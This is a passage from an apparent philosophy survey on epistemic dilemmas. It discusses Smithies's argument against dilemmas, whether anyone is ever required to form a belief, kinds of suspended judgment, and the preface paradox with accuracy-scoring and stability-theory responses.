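Declan Smithies argues that dilemmas would make it impossible to explain why rationality is worth having. The argument in Smithies (2026), *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, has four premises:

1. There is always some value in being epistemically rational, although other values may outweigh it.
2. To be epistemically rational is to satisfy all the requirements of epistemic rationality.
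3. In a dilemma, it is logically impossible to satisfy all of these requirements.
4. There is nothing of value in a logically impossible scenario.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 entail that being rational in a dilemma has no value, which contradicts premise 1. Smithies concludes that rationality never makes inconsistent demands.

The argument applies to conflicts within rationality, such as Knoks's case of Holmes and the drugged tea, but not to every alleged dilemma. If you believe that your mug is in the dishwasher, you satisfy all the requirements of rationality but break the requirement to believe only truths, so premise 3 is false in this case. To cover it, Smithies would have to claim that there is always value in satisfying every epistemic requirement, including any that concern truth or knowledge.

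Christensen, who thinks there are conflicts of this kind, replies that rationality comes in degrees. A more efficient car is better than a less efficient one, even though perfect efficiency is impossible, and more happiness is better than less, even if there is no limit to how happy someone could be. Similarly, more rational beliefs are better than less rational ones, whether or not anyone could be perfectly rational.

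Hughes wonders whether this reply answers Smithies's argument, since Smithies could agree that it is better to be more rational and still insist that the four premises are inconsistent. That is true, but Christensen's point gives a reason to reject one of them. "Being rational" can mean being perfectly rational, as it does in premise 2, or being rational to some degree. Premise 1 is plausible if it means that it is always worth being more rational, but then it doesn't conflict with the others. If it means that perfect rationality is always valuable, then by premise 4 it implies that perfect rationality is always possible, which a dilemmist denies.

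Smithies expects dilemmists to say that rationality is valuable only when it is possible, and replies that a theory of rationality should describe something that always has value. But rationality in Christensen's sense always has value, because there are always better and worse ways to respond to a situation. Smithies needs something similar, because on his own view perfect rationality includes being certain of every logical truth one considers, which human beings can only approximate. Any value in people's actual rationality must therefore come from being rational to some degree.

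Christensen's reply works less well when no option is better than any other, since there is then no more rational option to aim for. The dilemmist can still say that each option has some value because it satisfies one of the requirements. For example, someone who can keep only one of two promises does something worthwhile by keeping either, even if neither choice is better.

Hughes suggests rejecting premise 4 instead. Some recreational drugs make people happy but damage their health. If there is value in taking such a drug and value in not taking it, perhaps there would be even more value in doing both. This response is weaker. Being both happy and healthy would be better, and that isn't logically impossible, but the example gives no reason to think there would be anything good about both taking the drug and not taking it.

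### Dilemmas as a last resort

Some philosophers would allow that dilemmas are possible but accept them only if every other account of a case fails. One reason is that other accounts tend to be simpler. Someone who thinks that the mathematician should stand by her valid proof, whatever her colleagues say, needs only one requirement to explain the case, while a dilemmist needs two. Smithies thinks the changes that dilemmists make to the logic of obligation also count against their view. Hughes answers that fitting the data matters more than simplicity, and he questions whether theories with dilemmas are more complex overall.

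Worsnip worries that without some limit on conflicts, philosophers could propose new requirements too easily. Someone might claim that people are required to believe whatever most of their neighbours believe. The obvious objection is that your neighbours may believe something that your evidence counts against. If dilemmas are possible, the proposer can reply that both requirements are genuine and that people with misguided neighbours are in a dilemma. If philosophers made this reply often enough, they would end up with a long list of unconnected requirements and no way to shorten it.

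Hughes agrees that this would be a bad result but thinks philosophers can avoid it by requiring their theories to be simple, consistent and coherent. That seems right for the rule about neighbours. Hardly anyone thinks you do something wrong by disagreeing with neighbours who are mistaken, so the rule has nothing in its favour and we can reject it without assuming that requirements never conflict. Hughes's reply is harder to apply when both norms have real support, as in the mug case. There a dilemmist can count the conflict against a theory because it makes the theory less simple, but can't treat it as refuting either norm.

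Losing that way of refuting norms is a drawback only if it was reliable. If there are dilemmas, philosophers who reject a norm whenever it conflicts with another will sometimes reject a genuine one. So the methodological argument can't show that dilemmas don't exist, though it gives us a reason to look for a permissible attitude before accepting that there is none. Hughes's answer commits him to much the same approach. If he relies on simplicity to exclude unnecessary norms, he should prefer a theory without dilemmas whenever it is simpler and explains a case equally well.

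## Whether anyone is ever required to form a belief

Several alleged dilemmas, including the replica mug, depend on a duty to believe something. But perhaps all epistemic duties are negative, meaning that they sometimes forbid attitudes but never require anyone to form one.

Mark Nelson defended this view in a 2010 paper called "We Have No Positive Epistemic Duties". Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, traces the argument to what Nelson calls the "infinite justificational fecundity" of evidence. Suppose you glance out of a window and see a garden with one oak tree in it. What you see supports the belief that there is an oak in the garden. It also supports the beliefs that there is a tree, that there is a tree or a lighthouse, that there are fewer than 1,000 oaks, that there are fewer than 1,001, and so on without end. The argument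 goes roughly like this:

1. If evidence alone could require you to believe a claim, it would require you to believe every claim that it supports equally well.
2. One glance out of a window supports an unlimited number of claims equally well.
3. Nobody is required to believe an unlimited number of claims because of one glance.
4. So evidence alone never requires you to believe anything.

The third premise doesn't depend on "ought implies can". Even if you could spend the afternoon forming one belief after another about how many oaks there are not, you would do nothing wrong by stopping after the first. You also can't single out the belief that there is an oak as more useful or interesting, because your duty would then depend on more than your evidence.

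Nelson's conclusion still allows a conditional requirement on what you believe, like the one that Flowerree (2021) starts from in *When in Doubt, Withhold*: if you have any attitude to a claim, it must be the one that your evidence supports. You would break this requirement if you looked at the oak and disbelieved that there is a tree, but not if you never thought about trees.

If nobody has to believe anything, many alleged dilemmas lose one of the two requirements that were supposed to conflict. You can avoid a false belief about your mug by having no opinion about where it is. The mathematician doesn't have to accept her theorem, and Odegard's runner doesn't have to believe that he will win. Knoks's Holmes doesn't have to believe both that the maid did it and that his evidence doesn't support this. But this doesn't help Turri's poll-taker, because the requirements he faces are all prohibitions.

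### Attempts to limit the duty

Defenders of positive duties might try to shorten Nelson's list by saying that you only have to believe what is obvious to you. That excludes consequences that would take hours to work out, but the list is still endless, because it is just as obvious that the garden has fewer than 1,001 oaks as that it has fewer than 1,000.

They might say instead that believing so many things is no burden. You have probably believed for years that your shoes are smaller than the moon, even if you have never thought about it. Philosophers call such beliefs dispositional because they consist in being ready to agree with a claim and rely on it. Perhaps anyone who looks at the garden acquires all the simple beliefs about the number of oaks at once. If so, a duty to have them is easy to meet, and the third premise is less plausible. But this reply doesn't cover claims that are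 too long for anyone to grasp. Some philosophers would also say that you don't have these beliefs yet and are only disposed to form them if someone asks.

A more promising proposal limits the duty to questions you care about. If you want to know whether there is a tree outside and are looking straight at one, it does seem wrong not to believe that there is. Nelson could object that such a duty isn't purely epistemic, because it depends on your interests. But your interests might only determine which duties apply to you. Similarly, people have to obey the speed limit only if they choose to drive, but the duty comes from traffic law, not from their wish to get somewhere.

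Stapleford accepts that Nelson has cast doubt on whether we ever have a duty to add a particular belief, but he doesn't conclude that we have no positive duties. He compares epistemic duties to Kant's imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others. That duty doesn't specify whom to help or when, so you can walk past one charity collector without violating it, but you do violate it if you never help anyone. An imperfect duty to form beliefs wouldn't help a dilemmist, because the mug case needs a duty to believe one particular thing. Stapleford (2012), in *Epistemic Duties and Failure to Understand One's Evidence*, had already argued that we must proportion our beliefs to our evidence but have no duty to adopt any particular attitude. He reconciles these claims by applying the concept of duty to belief only indirectly.

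Other philosophers think we do have duties to believe particular things. W. K. Clifford claimed in the nineteenth century that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Simion defends a counterpart to this claim in *Resistance to Evidence*, the book that contains her chapter on dilemmas. She argues that people violate an epistemic obligation when they don't believe something for which they have easily available and undefeated evidence. Her examples include people who suspend judgment about climate change or vaccine safety.

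Simion answers the worry about too many beliefs in *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* by arguing that you only have to believe what you are in a position to know, and that your cognitive capacities limit how much that is. You don't have to form beliefs about everything in your visual field at once, and the most easily available facts take priority. She allows that there could be a problem if more facts than you could take in were exactly equally available. But capacity seems to be the wrong limit for the oak trees, because you could easily take in a few dozen more claims about how many there are, and it wouldn't be a failing not to bother.

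Someone who rejects positive duties can also explain much of what is wrong in Simion's examples. A person who reads strong evidence that a vaccine is safe and then suspends judgment breaks the conditional requirement, because her attitude doesn't fit her evidence. But this doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who has the evidence and never considers the question. Wrenn, in *Why There are no Epistemic Duties*, argues that any duties to believe, disbelieve or withhold judgment are really moral duties. That fits the case of a parent who never wonders whether his child's cough is serious. But if Wrenn is right, there are no epistemic duties, not even negative ones, so his view has the same drawback for most anti-dilemmists as Alston's argument.

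Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone is ever required to form a belief. Ichikawa (2022) points out in *You Ought to Have Known* that a norm of believing only what you know doesn't explain what is wrong with suspending judgment when you ought to believe, and looks for a knowledge-based norm that does. McGrath (2025) defends duties to believe against evidentialist objections in *We have positive epistemic duties*, and holds that people can have these duties even when they don't fully appreciate how strong their evidence is.

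Nelson's argument doesn't remove the dilemma for people who have already considered a question if they can no longer avoid having an attitude to it. Suppose that once you have wondered where your mug is, your only options are to believe that it is in the dishwasher, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. The conditional requirement then obliges you to believe it, because belief is the only one of the three that fits your evidence.

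### Ways of staying neutral

In *A puzzle about withholding*, Turri considers whether there is a fourth option besides believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment. He compares thinking about a claim to walking up to a large balance scale. You can step on to the right side, the left side or the centre, which stand for those three attitudes in order, or you can back away from the scale, which Turri calls "withdrawing" from the claim. Flowerree describes something similar, which she calls placing a question on hold. People do this for practical reasons, such as boredom or distraction, and she doesn't count it as a doxastic attitude.

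You could open the dishwasher, begin to wonder whether your mug is there, and then leave to answer the phone. You would have no attitude that conflicts with your evidence. It is less clear that you could keep looking at what seems to be your mug, still wanting to know where your mug is, and have no attitude at all.

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, connects suspending judgment with inquiry. Suppose a detective has good evidence that the butler is guilty but expects a DNA result tomorrow. It seems reasonable for her to suspend judgment until it arrives. But as Staffel explains in *Suspension in Inquiry*, on traditional accounts the attitude that is justified now depends on the evidence one has now, and the detective's evidence may already support believing that the butler is guilty. Matthew McGrath has proposed resolving this conflict by distinguishing ways of being neutral. The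 detective might then be permitted to wait for the result, even though it would be wrong for her to conclude that her present evidence is inadequate.

Lord and Sylvan (2024), in *Beginning in Wonder*, distinguish four kinds of neutrality:

- Strongly closed-minded neutrality is treating your evidence as insufficient and being disposed to ignore new information. This is a sensible attitude to the exact number of blades of grass in Central Park.
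- Weakly closed-minded neutrality is not treating your present evidence as enough for belief or disbelief, while leaving open that you might be persuaded later. Many religious agnostics have this attitude to the existence of God.
- Weakly open-minded neutrality is being disposed to try to settle the question, as a detective does during an investigation.
- Strongly open-minded neutrality is simply wondering about the question, which requires only that you be ready to respond to reasons that bear on it.

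Many philosophers have thought that suspending judgment is always permissible unless the evidence is decisive. If so, people could easily avoid many dilemmas by suspending judgment. Lord and Sylvan reject this view because they think being neutral can itself be a commitment. The agnostic takes a view about what to make of her evidence, and that view may be irrational if the evidence is good enough for belief, even if it isn't conclusive. They think only wondering is always permitted, because it involves no commitment.

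### Advice not to suspend judgment

Turri gives his case two other endings besides the one in which the hundred mathematicians all advise against suspending judgment. In one, they all advise the poll-taker to suspend judgment, and he should clearly follow their advice. In the other, they advise him against staying noncommittal in any way, including by withdrawing. He could then comply only by believing or disbelieving that the axioms entail the claim, and he has no reason to choose one over the other.

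The poll-taker can't choose on practical grounds either, because Turri stipulates that nothing depends on the answer and that the poll-taker has no preference among the attitudes. If a hundred experts told the poll-taker to believe the claim, or not to believe it, he should do as they say. Turri asks why it should be any different when they tell him not to suspend judgment.

In *On A Puzzle About Withholding*, Juan Comesaña answers that evidence justifies believing something by supporting it and disbelieving it by supporting its negation, but justifies suspending judgment by failing to support either. The mathematicians' testimony gives the poll-taker reason to think that they have not suspended judgment, but it doesn't support either answer. The poll-taker should therefore suspend judgment, even though they tell him not to.

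Suppose a hundred people look at a coin under a cup and tell you only that you shouldn't suspend judgment about whether it landed heads. You infer that they know how it landed. If you think they are equally likely to be certain of heads and certain of tails, your credence in heads should be the average of the two, (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. So deferring to them about the coin leads you to the neutral attitude they told you not to have.

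Turri could reply that his mathematicians are advising the poll-taker on what attitude to take, not just revealing that they have made up their own minds. He is willing to suppose that they are trained epistemologists too. But he stipulates that they don't know how little evidence the poll-taker has. They may reasonably but wrongly think that the poll-taker had earlier evidence which made it hard to choose between believing and suspending. That makes their advice easier to dismiss, because it then rests on a mistake about the poll-taker's evidence, which the poll-taker knows better than they do.

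The disagreement is about what makes suspending judgment rational. Turri is willing to grant Conee's point that a lack of evidence either way is a reason to suspend, but he thinks the experts' advice could outweigh this reason. For Comesaña, the lack of support is enough by itself to justify suspending, so only evidence for or against the claim could change the verdict. Flowerree agrees, and proposes that a rational person believes something if the evidence for it is strong enough, disbelieves it if the evidence against it is strong enough, and otherwise suspends. On this rule, some attitude is always permissible. A dilemmist might complain that the rule simply assumes there are no dilemmas of this kind, but the coin example supports it independently, since few people would think you are doing anything wrong by remaining undecided about how the coin landed.

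Simion tries to construct a harder case, with testimony on both sides. You know that Mary, John and Anna are equally trustworthy. Mary tells you when your train leaves, and John says it doesn't leave then. Anna says that your evidence for Mary's claim and your evidence against it differ in weight or, in another version, that you are not permitted to suspend judgment about the claim. Simion calls this an attempted trilemma. To turn it into a dilemma like Sophie's, she makes Anna the most trustworthy person you know, so that the reason against suspending judgment is the strongest.

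If Anna says only that your evidence isn't equally weighty, you can accept this and still suspend judgment, because the evidence could be slightly better on one side without being good enough for belief. If she says that you are not permitted to suspend, her advice does conflict with suspending, but she doesn't say whether Mary or John is right, so the answer to Turri applies here too. Making her more trustworthy doesn't help, just as having a thousand people look at the coin wouldn't. Simion herself suggests that perhaps you should suspend judgment about everything, including what your evidence supports.

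### Doubt about every attitude

Alexander argues in *The Problem of Respecting Higher-Order Doubt* that if you justifiably suspend judgment about which attitude to a claim is justified, then no attitude to that claim is justified.

Flowerree retells his example of Alfred and Simon, who are discussing the sceptical arguments that nobody can know anything about the external world. They agree that they shouldn't disbelieve that they have hands, but can't tell whether they are justified in believing it. Alfred believes it anyway. Simon criticises him for this and suspends judgment. But Simon can't tell whether suspending judgment is justified either, since the evidence might support belief, so Alfred makes the same criticism of him. Both rely on the principle that an attitude is justified only if you don't justifiably disbelieve, or justifiably suspend judgment about, the claim that it is justified.

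Flowerree thinks this principle is plausible for belief and disbelief but not for suspension. It would be strange for Alfred to say that he believes a claim because he can't tell whether the evidence supports it, but Simon could sensibly give that as his reason for suspending judgment.

Restricting the principle doesn't fully solve the problem, because under Flowerree's own rule Simon should suspend judgment only if his evidence isn't strong enough for belief or disbelief, and he can't work out whether it is. She therefore argues that there are two grounds for suspending judgment, and illustrates them with an urn of red and white balls. If you know only that half the balls are red, you should suspend judgment about whether the next one will be red, because your evidence doesn't favour either colour. Now suppose you have a long set of instructions that you know will give you the colour of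 the next ball if you do the calculations correctly. After several hours, you aren't confident in your answer. Your evidence settles the question, but you should still suspend judgment because you can't tell which answer it supports.

This makes what is rational depend partly on a person's abilities. In another of Flowerree's examples, Holmes and Watson have the same evidence, which shows that Moriarty is innocent of a certain crime. Holmes should believe this, but Watson can't follow the inference and should suspend judgment. A strict evidentialist can't accept this, because on that view the same attitudes fit the same evidence. But if Watson isn't allowed to suspend judgment, he is in a difficult position, since believing that Moriarty is innocent would be no better than a guess. Flowerree's amendment solves this problem. McGrath might still object that Watson is required to believe it,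 because McGrath holds that people can have duties to believe even when they don't fully appreciate the strength of their evidence.

### Whether wondering is always permitted

Lord and Sylvan don't think ordinary suspension is always safe. They imagine an oracle who is highly reliable, but not infallible, about what people should believe. As you consider a claim, she tells you that you shouldn't believe it, then that you shouldn't disbelieve it, and then that each of the more committed kinds of neutrality is wrong too. On Flowerree's rule, what she says about suspending would make no difference unless it were also strong evidence for or against the claim. Lord and Sylvan think her testimony can defeat your reasons for suspending, even if it is false. But they don't think she can make it wrong for you to wonder. If she tried, you could reasonably ask how it could be wrong to think a little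 more.

They support this by comparing wondering with belief. Over breakfast, you might start to wonder for no reason whether the philosopher Schelling was really an idealist. That isn't incoherent, but it would be incoherent to form the belief that he wasn't, knowing that you were doing so for no reason. They think the best explanation is that belief is by its nature subject to a norm against arbitrariness and wondering is not. They conclude that there are never epistemic reasons against wondering as such. Wondering might be a waste of time, but that is a practical reason against it.

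This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Wondering could be free of one norm and still be subject to others. For example, it might seem incoherent to wonder about something you already believe. Lord and Sylvan reply that even someone sure that she exists can wonder whether she does, perhaps while reading Peter Unger's paper "I Do Not Exist". That seems right, and it is hard to think of an epistemic norm that would forbid merely being responsive to reasons.

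Wondering may also not be the right kind of attitude. Flowerree says that considering a question is not a doxastic attitude, since people can start and stop doing it for practical reasons. If she is right, someone who only wonders has no doxastic attitude. If nobody is required to have one, the poll-taker could then avoid the dilemma by only wondering, but the oracle would have ruled out every doxastic attitude he could take.

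Even if wondering is always permissible, it can't resolve a conflict that includes a duty to believe. You can wonder whether your mug is in the dishwasher while believing that it is, or while not believing it. If you are required both to believe it and not to believe it, you will break one of these requirements whether or not you wonder. Lord and Sylvan accept that people ought to have an attitude when they have decisive reasons for it. Their general strategy is therefore to argue first that one of the conflicting requirements isn't genuine, and only then to offer wondering as an option that is always permissible. In the mug case, they would have to show either that you don't have to believe what you see or that you aren't required to avoid false beliefs.

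## Consistency and the preface paradox

The replica mug and the mathematician's theorem each raise a problem about a single claim. Other alleged dilemmas involve several beliefs that are each supported by the evidence but are jointly inconsistent. The evidentialist argument does not rule out such combinations of beliefs.

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if they could all be true together. Many philosophers have thought that rationality requires consistency. This would be a structural requirement, about how a person's attitudes fit together, whereas the requirement to believe what one's evidence supports is substantive.

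The consistency requirement has two readings. Suppose you believe that the library opens every Monday, that today is Monday, and that the library is closed today. On the wide-scope reading, you ought to avoid this combination, and you can comply by giving up any of the three beliefs. On a narrow-scope reading, your existing beliefs determine which one you must give up. Because you believe the first two, you ought not to believe that the library is closed, which is bad advice if you have just found it locked. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, draws the same distinction for a related rule about the consequences of one's beliefs, and argues that a concern for accuracy supports only the wide-scope version.

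On the wide-scope reading, you can always comply with the consistency requirement by dropping beliefs, since someone with no beliefs is consistent. You can be consistent even if you could never check all your beliefs. So the consistency requirement can create a dilemma only in combination with a requirement that forbids dropping beliefs. If you can't avoid having an attitude to a question, it is enough to require that any attitude you have fit your evidence.

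### An author who admits to mistakes

David Makinson described the best-known conflict between these requirements in 1965. An author has carefully researched a long book and believes every claim in it. In the preface she writes, and believes, that the book surely contains a mistake somewhere, because every earlier book on the subject did. But her beliefs can't all be true, since if every claim in the body is true, the preface is wrong.

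Suppose a writer's book makes 5,000 independent claims, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true on her evidence. The chance that all of them are true is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 99.3 per cent, and the expected number of errors is 5. If a probability of 99 per cent is enough for belief, her evidence supports believing each of the 5,000 claims and also believing that at least one of them is false. These 5,001 beliefs are jointly inconsistent.

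The paradox doesn't depend on errors being independent, which they often aren't, since one unreliable archive might cause errors throughout a chapter. In Hughes's version, you write down a million of your beliefs, and a team of expert fact-checkers tells you that exactly one is wrong. If you have no reason to suspect some more than others, each belief has a one in a million chance of being false.

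The author could restore consistency in several ways, but none is attractive. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, illustrates them with a visitors' book in which each friend records an interesting fact and the last one writes that an earlier entry is mistaken. Rejecting only the last entry would be dogmatic, and believing nothing in the book would be sceptical. You can't give up just the false entry, because you don't know which it is, and giving up a few others would be arbitrary. There is also the strange result that if the author gives up only her belief in the first claim of her book, her remaining beliefs entail that this claim is false.

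*The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* sets out the general problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Your evidence sometimes supports only incoherent beliefs.
2. Rationality always requires your evidence to support your beliefs.
3. Rationality always requires your beliefs to be coherent.
4. Rationality never makes inconsistent demands.

Someone with no beliefs would satisfy the second and third claims, so the second must also require people to hold the beliefs that their evidence supports. A dilemmist can then reject the fourth claim and say that the author does something wrong whatever she believes. Anti-dilemmists have to reject one of the others. Smithies rejects the first and holds that evidence never supports incoherent beliefs. But in the author's case, many philosophers reject the third, at least if coherence includes consistency.

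### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

One reason to doubt the consistency requirement is that the author seems to do better by breaking it. Easwaran imagines someone who cares only about believing truths and not believing falsehoods. A true belief gains her R points, a false one costs her W points, and she scores nothing for a claim she doesn't believe. If a claim has probability p, the expected score for believing it is

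p × R − (1 − p) × W.

This is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W). For example, if a true belief scores +1 and a false one scores −9, believing pays when the probability is above 9/10. The author's options then look like this:

| Claim | Probability | Expected score for believing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one claim in the book | 99.9% | +0.99 |
| Some claim in the book is false | 99.3% | +0.93 |
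| Every claim in the book is true | 0.7% | −8.93 |

To maximise her expected score, she should believe each claim and also believe that at least one of them is false, but not believe that the whole book is correct. She is certain to lose 9 points for at least one false belief, but giving up any of her 5,001 beliefs would lower her expected score.

In some cases, inconsistent beliefs are certain to score better than suspending judgment. Suppose exactly one of eleven suspects committed a crime, and each is equally likely to have done it. If you believe of each suspect that he is innocent, you will have ten true beliefs and one false one, which scores 10 − 9 = 1 whoever did it. If you suspend judgment about all of them, you will score 0. You can also believe that one of the eleven is guilty, which adds another point and makes your beliefs inconsistent.

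Some inconsistent beliefs are still ruled out. If you believe both a claim and its negation, you always score 1 − 9 = −8, so you would do better with neither belief. More generally, with these scores, an inconsistent set of ten or fewer beliefs is never worth holding. If each of ten beliefs is more than 90 per cent likely, the chance that at least one is false is less than 10 × 10 = 100 per cent, so it must be possible for all of them to be true. A heavier penalty for false beliefs raises this limit.

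Easwaran also proves that if you believe exactly the claims whose probability is above the threshold, and every possible situation has some chance of being actual, then no other set of beliefs is at least as accurate in every situation and more accurate in some. The author meets these conditions if she treats every other claim in the same way, so no other set of beliefs improves on hers in the way that neutrality improves on a contradiction.

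### What accuracy shows about consistency

Philosophers have also used accuracy to argue for consistency. Daoust analyses a simple argument of this kind about contradictory pairs of beliefs. With the scores above, the options are:

| Attitude to a claim | Score if it is true | Score if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believing it only | +1 | −9 |
| Disbelieving it only | −9 | +1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
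| Both | −8 | −8 |

Neither believing nor disbelieving a claim scores better than doing both, whether the claim is true or false. It seems to follow that one ought to be consistent. But Niko Kolodny has argued that nobody has a reason to be consistent as such, because consistent beliefs can all be false. In the table, for example, someone who disbelieves a true claim without also believing it is consistent but scores −9, which is worse than the −8 for holding both attitudes.

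Daoust reconciles the two arguments by distinguishing reasons against being inconsistent from reasons for being consistent. You might have a strong reason not to drink gin, but that doesn't give you a reason to drink petrol. Similarly, the accuracy argument shows that you ought not to have both attitudes, but it doesn't give you a reason for every way of avoiding the combination. Daoust admits that the distinction disappears if we treat all the consistent options as one. But "you ought to be consistent" is then a weaker claim than the one Kolodny denied.

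A dilemmist could accept Daoust's conclusion, since a reason against being inconsistent could still conflict with the evidence. But the argument covers only contradictory pairs. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100 per cent, so they can't both be above 90 per cent, and the evidence never supports believing both. The author's 5,001 beliefs do create a conflict, but the same scoring favours inconsistency there. So this kind of accuracy argument supports consistency only where there is no dilemma.

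Siscoe's survey *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* describes an objection from Florian Steinberger and Mattias Skipper. The argument against believing contradictory pairs works only if a false belief lowers the accuracy score by more than a true belief raises it. The usual justification is that believing a contradictory pair would otherwise be acceptable, when it is obviously irrational. But this uses a judgment about rationality to set the scores, which were supposed to explain what is rational.

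Siscoe also describes a repair by Matthew Hewson, who judges a set of beliefs only by how it scores in the situations in which all its beliefs are true. There are no such situations for an inconsistent set, so it can never be permissible. This would bring back the consistency requirement for sets of every size, and with it the author's predicament. But it is hard to see why someone who cares about accuracy should ignore the situations in which one of her beliefs is false, especially when she is almost certain to be in one.

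### Giving up the requirement

The most direct way to deny that the author is in a dilemma is to say that she has done nothing wrong. Christensen, who accepts dilemmas elsewhere, argued in his 2004 book *Putting Logic in Its Place* that logic constrains rational degrees of confidence and that all-or-nothing beliefs need not be consistent. Fitelson's slides *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, which include joint work with Easwaran, present the paradox as a clash between a consistency requirement and an evidential one. Fitelson thinks attempts to keep the consistency requirement lead to implausible views about what evidence supports. He still wants some coherence requirements for belief, so he proposes weaker ones based on accuracy.

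Littlejohn reaches a similar verdict without assuming that high probability is enough for belief. In his main example, you receive a hundred letters from trustworthy relatives, each reporting the death of a different family member. You are 95 per cent confident in each letter, so the expected number of mistakes is five. It still seems rational to believe each letter and to grieve for each person. If it weren't, hardly anyone could rationally hold a large number of beliefs.

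Now suppose a reliable source tells you that exactly one of the letters is mistaken. If you believe the source and go on believing all the letters, your beliefs are inconsistent. But your confidence in each letter should rise from 95 to 99 per cent. A defender of consistency has to say that you could rationally believe all the letters when you expected five mistakes, but can't when you know there is only one.

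This is a strong argument. A defender could reply that the news counts against the set as a whole, because the letters can no longer all be right. But if the letters were independent, the chance that all of them were right was only 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, before the news. Losing so small a chance does not seem enough to make a hundred beliefs irrational.

Martin Smith argues for the other side. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and 99 of them are thieves. If it is permissible to convict one of them on this evidence, it is permissible to convict them all, but then the court would knowingly convict an innocent person. Smith thinks it makes no moral difference that the court doesn't know which person is innocent. By analogy, believing all the letters would be like believing a letter that you know is mistaken.

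Littlejohn denies that these are alike. He thinks that courts should often convict many people on good evidence even when they know that one of the convictions is mistaken. He likewise thinks that we should compare believing each letter with suspending judgment about it, and that the set of beliefs isn't a further thing to evaluate. On that view, knowing that there is a mistake matters only if it makes some particular letter too doubtful to believe. This last step won't persuade someone who accepts a structural requirement, because such requirements apply to combinations of beliefs. The comparison between expecting five mistakes and knowing of one is more persuasive because it doesn't assume that only individual beliefs matter.

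The main problem with giving up consistency is that it becomes harder to say when people may reason from several beliefs at once. For any claim in the author's book, the other 4,999 claims and her admission that the book contains an error together entail that the claim is false. She may believe every one of these premises, but the conclusion is only 0.1 per cent likely. So she must be allowed to believe the premises of a valid argument without believing its conclusion.

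Small doubts about the premises add up. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the author may believe the conjunction of any 105 of her claims, because 0.999^105 is just over 0.9, but not the conjunction of 106. When confidence in each claim is close to the threshold, even a conjunction of two can fall below it. Suppose you are 91 per cent confident that your train will be on time and 91 per cent confident that your bus will be, and the two are independent. You may believe each of these claims but not their conjunction, which has a probability of only 83 per cent.

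Even if large sets of beliefs need not be consistent, people can still criticise each other for contradicting themselves. If a lawyer shows that three of a witness's statements can't all be true, at least one of them is no more than two-thirds likely. Inconsistency in a small set is therefore good evidence that some belief in it is badly supported, which may explain why it seemed plausible to require that all of a person's beliefs be consistent.

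Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, try to provide probability-free rules for reasoning from several beliefs. They construct a parallel paradox about obligations, propose a restriction on the rules for combining obligations, and apply the same restriction to belief. On their account, high confidence is sufficient but not necessary for rational belief. If people can apply such rules without calculating probabilities, giving up consistency would be less harmful than the author's example suggests.

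### Asking more of belief than high probability

Other anti-dilemmists keep the consistency requirement and deny that the author's evidence supports all 5,001 beliefs. The lottery paradox lends this view some support. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose, exactly as likely as each claim in the book is to be true. But many people think you shouldn't believe outright that your ticket has lost before the result is announced. If they are right, high probability isn't enough to justify belief, and perhaps the author shouldn't believe that her book contains an error just because it probably does.

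The simplest account of this kind is that belief requires certainty. You can't be certain that your ticket has lost, and the author isn't certain of her claims or of the preface. Siscoe points out that this avoids both paradoxes but makes almost all ordinary beliefs irrational. It also can't explain how people can rationally be more confident of some beliefs than of others.

Another proposal is that a belief is rational only if it is likely enough to be knowledge. Julien Dutant and Branden Fitelson develop a version in which a belief scores positively when the believer is in a position to know the claim, and negatively otherwise. You can tell in advance that the odds alone won't let you know your ticket has lost, so you shouldn't believe that it has. The author, however, probably knows most of what she has written. She may also be in a position to know that the book contains a mistake, for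 example if a reliable fact-checker told her so. The proposal therefore solves the lottery paradox but still permits inconsistent beliefs in the preface case. Littlejohn, who prefers a view of this kind, accepts this result.

A stricter rule, to believe only what you know, would guarantee consistency because everything known is true. But to follow it, the author would have to give up every claim she doesn't know, and she can't tell which these are. The rule would replace the conflict between evidence and consistency with a conflict between evidence and knowledge, like the one in the mug case.

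Smith's own account does better at preserving consistency. Smith holds that evidence justifies a belief only if, were the belief false, that would need a special explanation. An error in a trusted relative's letter would need one, but a particular lottery ticket could win without one. So the author could believe her claims without believing the preface, since an error-free book would be surprising but need not call for a special explanation. The account works less well when a reliable fact-checker has told her that the book contains a mistake. She then has the same kind of evidence for the mistake as for many of her claims, and Smith has to say that she loses justification for something she believed.

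Leitgeb (2014) defends the stability theory in *The Stability Theory of Belief*. On this theory, a rational belief needs a credence that is both high and stable. Roughly, the credence has to stay high when you suppose anything your beliefs leave open. The theory guarantees that your beliefs are consistent and that you can reason freely from all of them together. But the author in the preface paradox can't rationally believe everything in her book, because she would then have to believe the conjunction of all 5,000 claims, which has a credence of 0.7 per cent.

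She also can't keep just a few of the claims. Suppose she believes only the first, which has a credence of 99.9 per cent. Her beliefs don't rule out that either the first claim is false or all the others are. Given that supposition, the first claim is almost certainly false, because one mistake is far more likely than 4,999. Her high credence in the first claim is therefore not stable. If she considered only whether the first claim was true, without distinguishing between possibilities for the others, her credence would be stable and she could believe it.

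What she may believe therefore depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. Staffel notes that Leitgeb emphasises this, and that he leaves open how the context sets the threshold for belief. The drawback is that the author could lose a rational belief about, say, the date of a battle just by thinking about the rest of her book in more detail, without learning anything about the battle.

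Some philosophers argue that the author was never inconsistent, because what she believes depends on context. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, defends this conclusion with a theory of belief called sensitivism. On views of this kind, the author can ignore the possibility of error while defending a particular claim, but not while writing the preface, so she never has all 5,001 beliefs in the same context. This removes the conflict without weakening either requirement. But it is awkward if she stops believing what is in the book when she admits in the preface that it contains mistakes. If a reader asked her at that moment for the date of the battle, she would presumably answer without hesitation.

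### Confidence instead of belief

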